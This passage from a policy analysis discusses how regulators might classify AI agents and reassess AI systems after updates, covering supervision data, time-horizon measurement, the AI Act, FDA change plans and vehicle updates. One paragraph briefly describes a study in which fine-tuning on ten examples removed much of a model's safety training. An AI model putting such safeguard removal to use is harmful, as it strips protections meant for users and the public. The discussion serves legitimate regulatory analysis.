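The fallback is the hardest part to copy. A car in trouble can often slow down and stop, but an agent that stops halfway through moving the payroll may leave some employees with two salaries and others with none. Designers can sometimes solve this by preparing all the changes on a copy and applying them together, but an agent cannot withdraw an email that a customer has already read. An agent's developer would therefore have to define a safe fallback for each kind of consequential action, not just provide an off switch.

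### How people use their agents

A driver has the same role whenever a particular driving automation feature is on, but many agents let users change how closely they supervise the agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and in other companies' products built on its models.

Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was steady across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may have learned to trust the agent or given it more ambitious tasks.

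By default, users have to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary.

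That explanation is plausible, but experienced users may also do harder work that needs more corrections. An interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed. Anthropic's caution against requiring approval for every action deserves some weight, because people may approve long lists of routine actions without reading them. But the company sells the agent and benefits from lighter rules, so a regulator would want to see how many errors each style of supervision catches.

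In data from other companies' products, harder tasks had less human supervision. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Of the nearly one million actions sampled, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

These figures are rough. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Some of the actions may have been simulations, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer reviewed the work later. The data also come from a single developer and are nearly a year old. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. For many of them, supervising an agent has become a large part of the job.

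Anthropic concludes that autonomy depends on the product and the user as well as the model. This makes an agent harder to classify before sale. A user can quickly switch from approving every action to approving none, which could move the same product up several of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels.

### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures something closer to capability. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long human experts need for each task in a set, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on those tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

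METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. At about the same time, Claude Code's 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a model may finish five hours of human work much faster. Anthropic nevertheless thinks that users allow its models less autonomy than they could handle. METR's estimate is weak evidence for that, because a 50% success rate is far too low for letting an agent run payroll unsupervised. The same rate may be alarming for a cyberattack, since the attacker can try again.

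A legal threshold based on time horizons would be subject to large measurement errors. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the threshold were 24 hours, nobody could confidently say whether the model was above or below it. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the set of tasks it used.

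The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true horizon behind a 12-hour estimate could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The rate of improvement changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so regulators can trust the trend more than any one model's score.

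A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

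Horizons also vary by type of work. METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because models had trouble interpreting what was on the screen. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer use. Models have improved since those measurements, but an office agent would still need to be tested on office work.

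On 20 November 2026, METR released new measurements, with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the update's full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes rapid gains on tasks that software can check and weaker results on tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. A regulator would most like to measure judgment, but people have to score such work, which makes the tests slower and more open to dispute.

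### Permissions, capability or deployment

A regulator could classify an agent by the actions its permissions allow it to take without a person's consent. An agent that can only read a calendar would be in a low class, and one that can pay invoices would be in a higher one. An assessor can check permissions before the agent runs, and those permissions limit the damage even if the model is more capable than expected. Machinery law already imposes a similar limit by requiring a control system to keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space.

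Permissions are less informative when the tools are general. An agent allowed to read files and send email can leak every file it can read, though each permission looks ordinary. An agent with a web browser and the user's passwords can do almost anything the user can do online, so most useful agents might end up in the top class. Permissions can also make an agent look too safe. A hiring agent that can only write a score in one column of a spreadsheet may still keep hundreds of applicants from getting an interview, because a recruiter acts on the scores.

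Classifying by capability would cover uses that the provider never mentioned, and a vendor could not avoid it by changing the product's description. It suits dangers that come from the model itself, such as help with a biological weapon. But all four products in the earlier comparison would be in the same class, because they use the same model. The appointment booker would face the same rules as the car, while a weak agent with permission to delete a database might face none. Measurement errors make this worse, but even a perfect capability test would not show what a company had connected the model to.

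The remaining option is to classify each deployment, meaning a particular agent with its tools, users and supervision. This ties the classification most closely to the facts that determine harm, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for regular reappraisals of this kind. But these reappraisals are difficult to carry out. A dental practice with six employees cannot be expected to test an agent as thoroughly as its developer could, and the developer does not know how the practice will use it. Even Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests it receives from a customer's agent into a single session.

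Permissions are probably the best starting point for classifying agents that act through software, because the provider can set them and the customer can understand them. The provider could classify the office agent by the widest permissions it allows and offer a locked version in a lower class. The dental practice could then buy a version that books appointments but cannot open medical records or make payments, and would not have to judge the model. The purpose test would still be necessary if the practice wanted the agent to choose a new receptionist, because a list of permissions would not show that the agent was deciding who gets a job.

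## Reclassifying a system after it changes

The dental practice's booking agent belongs in a low class only as long as it just books appointments. The vendor could send an update that lets it answer patients' questions about symptoms, or the agent could learn from past bookings to put some patients ahead of others. The practice could connect it to the medical records, or a manager could ask it to choose a new receptionist. After any of these changes, the class assigned at sale may be wrong.

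Repeating the whole assessment after every change would discourage vendors from fixing bugs, so each set of rules is meant to require reassessment only for important changes.

| Rules | What triggers a new assessment or new duties | If the maker planned the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machinery Regulation | A new hazard or higher risk that calls for certain protective measures | No new assessment |
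| AI Act, high-risk systems | An effect on compliance, or a different intended purpose | No new assessment if the first one foresaw the change |
| US medical device rules | A possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | No new submission if the FDA authorised the plan |
| UN Regulation 156 | An effect on a vehicle system that an authority has approved | The approval may still need extending |
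| Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | Another company's modification that uses over a third of the original training compute | Makes no difference |

### Substantial modification in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines substantial modification narrowly. The change can be physical or digital, but the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it, and it must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either extra measures for stability or mechanical strength, or new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system. If a factory doubles the speed of a robot arm and therefore has to wire a light curtain into the safety controls, the change meets this definition and the factory takes on the manufacturer's duties.

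The definition suits learned software poorly. Suppose a contractor retrains the packing robot's stop camera, and the new network misses more crouching workers. The risk has increased, but the obvious remedy is a better network, not an added guard or a stronger frame. Read literally, the Regulation treats the retraining as a substantial modification only if the factory needs another protective device to compensate for the camera. A manufacturer's own bad update might also fall outside the definition because the manufacturer planned it, although authorities can still act against an unsafe machine.

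Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or modifies the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment under Article 43(4), even if the same customer keeps using it. If another company makes such a change, it becomes the provider under Article 25.

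The phrase "affects compliance" could cover many changes. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. The Commission's general guide to product law is more lenient, and treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. It also allows manufacturers to reuse tests of anything the modification did not touch when a new assessment is needed.

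CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition of substantial modification to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using the software to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer a provider. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the paper's series had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

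Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the software for all its vacancies, retrain it each year on recent applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's menu. The menu suggests the vendor expected customers to change the cut-off, but it is weak evidence that the vendor tested every setting. CERRE wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count, and warns against a reading so broad that companies stop improving their systems.

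A provider can reduce the uncertainty by describing likely changes in the first assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. But hiring software needs no notified body, so the provider itself writes the first assessment, decides which changes it foresaw and judges whether a later change goes beyond them. Nobody outside the company checks the assessment or these decisions unless an authority asks for the file.

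When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider must give the customer the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider had clearly stated that the system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The July 2026 amendments made failure to cooperate punishable by a fine. But the Act does not seem to require the customer to tell the original provider about the change, so the original provider, which knows the system best, may never learn of it.

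### The FDA's change plans

In the United States, the maker of a cleared medical device normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker make listed changes later without another submission. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

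The maker of the sepsis alarm might plan to retrain its network once a year on new hospital records. The protocol could require a test on 5,000 hospital stays kept out of training. The maker would release the new version only if it caught at least 80% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in no more than 10% of the other stays. If the new version failed the test, hospitals would keep the old one. The plan would not cover using the alarm for children or adding doctors' notes to its inputs.

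The FDA's approach is stricter than the AI Act's exception for foreseen changes, because the FDA reviews both the planned change and the test the new version has to pass. It also takes more work, and the maker has to know years ahead what it will want to change.

Only a minority of AI devices have such a plan. The FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices before Congress acted, and most of those cleared since then also appear to lack one. Makers of devices without a plan have to judge each update against the ordinary rule, and they can get it wrong. In March 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, for changing a sensor material without a new clearance. That change was to hardware, but the same rule applies to software.

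It is hard to tell how often updates to medical AI cause harm. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. It grouped the recalls by what went wrong, such as a measurement error, so the totals do not show how many followed an update.

### Software updates in vehicles

UN Regulation 156, on vehicle software updates, applies in the European Union and many other places, but not in the United States. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, testing and recording updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects an approved system, such as the steering, or adds a function the vehicle lacked when it was approved. If the update affects an approved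 system, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended before releasing the update.

The Regulation also requires the manufacturer to protect updates against tampering and tell the owner what they change. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. These precautions are useful if a download is interrupted, but they cannot ensure that the vehicle drives well after an update is installed correctly.

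Both kinds of failure have occurred recently in the United States. In October 2025 a faulty update caused some Jeep Wrangler hybrids to lose power while people were driving them, and the manufacturer sent out another update to correct it. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 driverless cars because the cars could pass stopped school buses. Waymo had changed the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations after the company said it had fixed the problem. Showing that a repair works on real streets takes much longer than installing it on every car.

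No comparable cases exist under the EU rules on substantial modification, because neither the AI Act's high-risk duties nor the Machinery Regulation applies yet.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A company that fine-tunes another developer's general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model, but the AI Act does not specify when. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

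For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is therefore 10^25. A fine-tune that uses 10^22 operations uses a thousandth of that. If the model has 300 billion parameters, this is enough to train it on about 5.6 billion tokens, the equivalent of tens of thousands of books. A company could use that much text to teach the model a specialist skill without taking on any of a model provider's duties.

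Removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. That model is now out of date, but a threshold set at a third of the training compute could not cover a change this small in any model.

The criterion can also miss a large gain in ability. If another company had turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, the change would have stayed below the threshold, because that training took only an estimated 20% of the compute used to train V3.

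The European Commission expects few modifications to exceed the threshold at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. It made the threshold relative because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. It also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. That is a good reason to give duties to those whose modifications exceed the threshold, but it doesn't show that the original provider can foresee the effects of every smaller modification.

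Because the criterion is only indicative, an authority could still argue that a company that removes safeguards has significantly changed the systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes that argument harder, since it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass the one-third threshold. Neither the FAQ nor the document that sets out the criterion is binding.

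If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Oddly, this means a company could become a provider only because the original developer kept its compute secret. Suppose a company uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune a model that was trained with 9 × 10^24 and is not classified as posing systemic risk. The threshold is 3 × 10^24 if the company knows the original figure, but about 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't and cannot estimate it, so the fine-tune exceeds only the lower threshold.

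A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties. Under the guidelines, later training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

### A stronger model in the same product

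Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool that ranks applicants by predicted fit replaces the tool's language model with a stronger one, without changing the tool's intended purpose. The vendor has not trained anything, so the one-third rule does not apply, and the new model's developer is responsible for the model itself.

Under the AI Act, the result depends on whether the swap affects compliance. In the vendor's tests, the share of applicants whose job performance was predicted correctly might have risen from 80% with the old model to 85% with the new one, while accuracy for applicants over 50 fell from 78% to 72%. The tool would then be more accurate on average but less accurate for a group that the Act's rules on bias are partly meant to protect. The vendor can find this out only by testing, so it cannot assume a stronger model leaves compliance unaffected.

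The vendor could avoid a new assessment if the first one included a plan for the swap, though CERRE treats this as an open question. Such a plan should probably qualify only if it specifies the tests that a replacement must pass, as the FDA's plans do. Otherwise, any vendor could avoid reassessment by writing in its file that the model may change.

The same swap leads to different results in other products.

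| Product | Likely result of the swap |
| --- | --- |
| Packing robot whose model chooses grips | No substantial modification, if the laser scanner still protects people and the new grips need no new guards |
| Car that steers on motorways while the driver watches | Still SAE Level 2, but the manufacturer must check whether the approval needs extending |
| Hospital assistant cleared by the FDA | Probably a new submission, unless an authorised plan covers the replacement |
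| US clinical software exempt from FDA review | Still exempt if doctors can review the basis of the new model's advice |
| Hiring tool | A new assessment if compliance is affected and the first assessment did not foresee the swap |

The maker of the hospital assistant may have little choice about when to switch models, because developers retire old ones. A plan written two years earlier could hardly describe a model that did not exist yet. The maker could negotiate longer access to the old version, or, if the FDA accepted a description that general, use the plan to set out the tests any successor would have to pass.

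An office agent outside the high-risk class would not need a new assessment, even if a stronger model made it much more dangerous with the same permissions. For example, if the new model can use payroll software that the old one could not, the agent can do more damage with the same tools. CERRE raises a related difficulty with agents that can plan and use tools. Such an agent may start doing high-risk work on its own, but Article 25 is written for a person or company that changes the system's purpose.

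### Small changes that add up

Small updates can add up to a change that would not be allowed in a single update. If each update may reduce accuracy by up to one percentage point, ten updates that each reduce it by half a point will take a system from 90% to 85% without breaking the limit. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges the cost. Comparing each new version with the one originally assessed, as well as with its predecessor, would catch much of this drift with little extra work.

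Changing one system can also cause trouble in another. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses one vendor's software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. A second vendor's software takes that estimate into account when it suggests anaesthetic doses, and a third vendor's uses it to determine how sensitive the ward alarms should be. The first vendor recalibrates its software on newer data, as its plan allows, and the estimates improve.

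Suppose the ward software sets tighter alarms for anyone with a risk above 10%. A patient who would have scored 12% now scores 8% and gets looser alarms, although neither the patient nor the ward software has changed. The third vendor chose its cut-off for the old scores and may not know they have changed. Nobody has made a substantial modification, so the definition doesn't cover this case. The hospital is best placed to notice, because only it can see all the systems, but it needs the vendors to warn it before they recalibrate anything.

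### Designs already on the market

The AI Act's grace period exempts high-risk designs already on the market until they change significantly, which gives some companies a reason to avoid any changes. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council made the exemption depend on when the first unit of a design went on the market. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell a thousand more of the same design in 2030 under the exemption.

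A system loses the exemption after a "significant" change in design, while a system already under the rules is reassessed after a "substantial" modification. The amendment does not define "significant" or explain how the two terms relate. Recital 39 describes the exemption as lasting while the design "remains unchanged", but then as ending with a significant change. This leaves unclear whether a system stays exempt after a security patch, which changes the design but not significantly. It would be perverse to penalise a vendor for fixing a vulnerability. It is also unclear what counts as a "unit" when all customers use one copy of the software over the internet.

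Replacing the language model in 2028 would probably count as a significant change, and the vendor would then have to comply in full. The vendor might instead keep selling a ranker trained on data about employees hired before 2027, even as the jobs and applicants change. The 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities does not cover private employers.

Robot makers cannot count on the same exemption. The Commission would have to write any grace period for their existing designs into the delegated acts that will add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.
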